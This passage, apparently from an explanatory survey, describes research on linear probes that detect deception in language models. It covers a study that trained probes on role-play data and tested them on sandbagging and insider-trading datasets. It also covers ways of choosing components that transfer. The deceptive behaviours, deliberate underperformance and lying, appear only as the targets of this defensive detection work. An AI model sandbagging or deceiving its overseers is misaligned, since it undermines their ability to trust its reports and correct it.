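The groups also have to match the artefact. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that worst-group training can fail when they don't. If the researcher groups her statements by length but the probe uses vocabulary, balancing the groups may change little. *AGRO* (2022) tries to avoid this mismatch by training a second model to find groups with high error, though difficult examples can cause high error even without an artefact.

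### Selecting the directions that transfer

A probe may fail on a new dataset even though its training data contained a direction that would have worked better. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, Report and Confirm. All of these datasets came from the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

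Yoo and Skapars first found the 100 principal components of the role-play hidden states, the directions along which the states vary most. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. The probe's weights always came from role-play, but the search used target labels to choose the components. They tested each selection on target examples that the search had not used.

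The search selected an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for sandbagging. The table gives the AUROCs for Report and sandbagging. On Confirm, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

| Probe trained on role-play | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
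| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The selected components came close to the performance of probes trained on the target datasets, which had AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950. The role-play data must therefore contain directions that also separate the classes in the target datasets, and the ordinary probe failed because it gave too much weight to other directions. A researcher might not be able to find the useful directions without target labels. They also might not represent deception, because the search would select any component that separated the classes, including one that matched an artefact of the target dataset.

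Simple rules did not find the right components. Choosing those with the most variance worked only on Confirm. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did about as well as using all the coordinates. Even choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging, because a component can separate the classes in both datasets, but in opposite directions.

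Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that uses no target data. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated how well that contrast should generalise, from 1 to 10. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. On Report, a probe trained on these components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

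This method uses a language model, instead of labels for the artefact, to judge which contrasts are specific to role-play. It could miss an artefact that isn't obvious from 16 examples. It also needs training data that separates the artefact and deception into different components, which may not be possible if the two always occur together.
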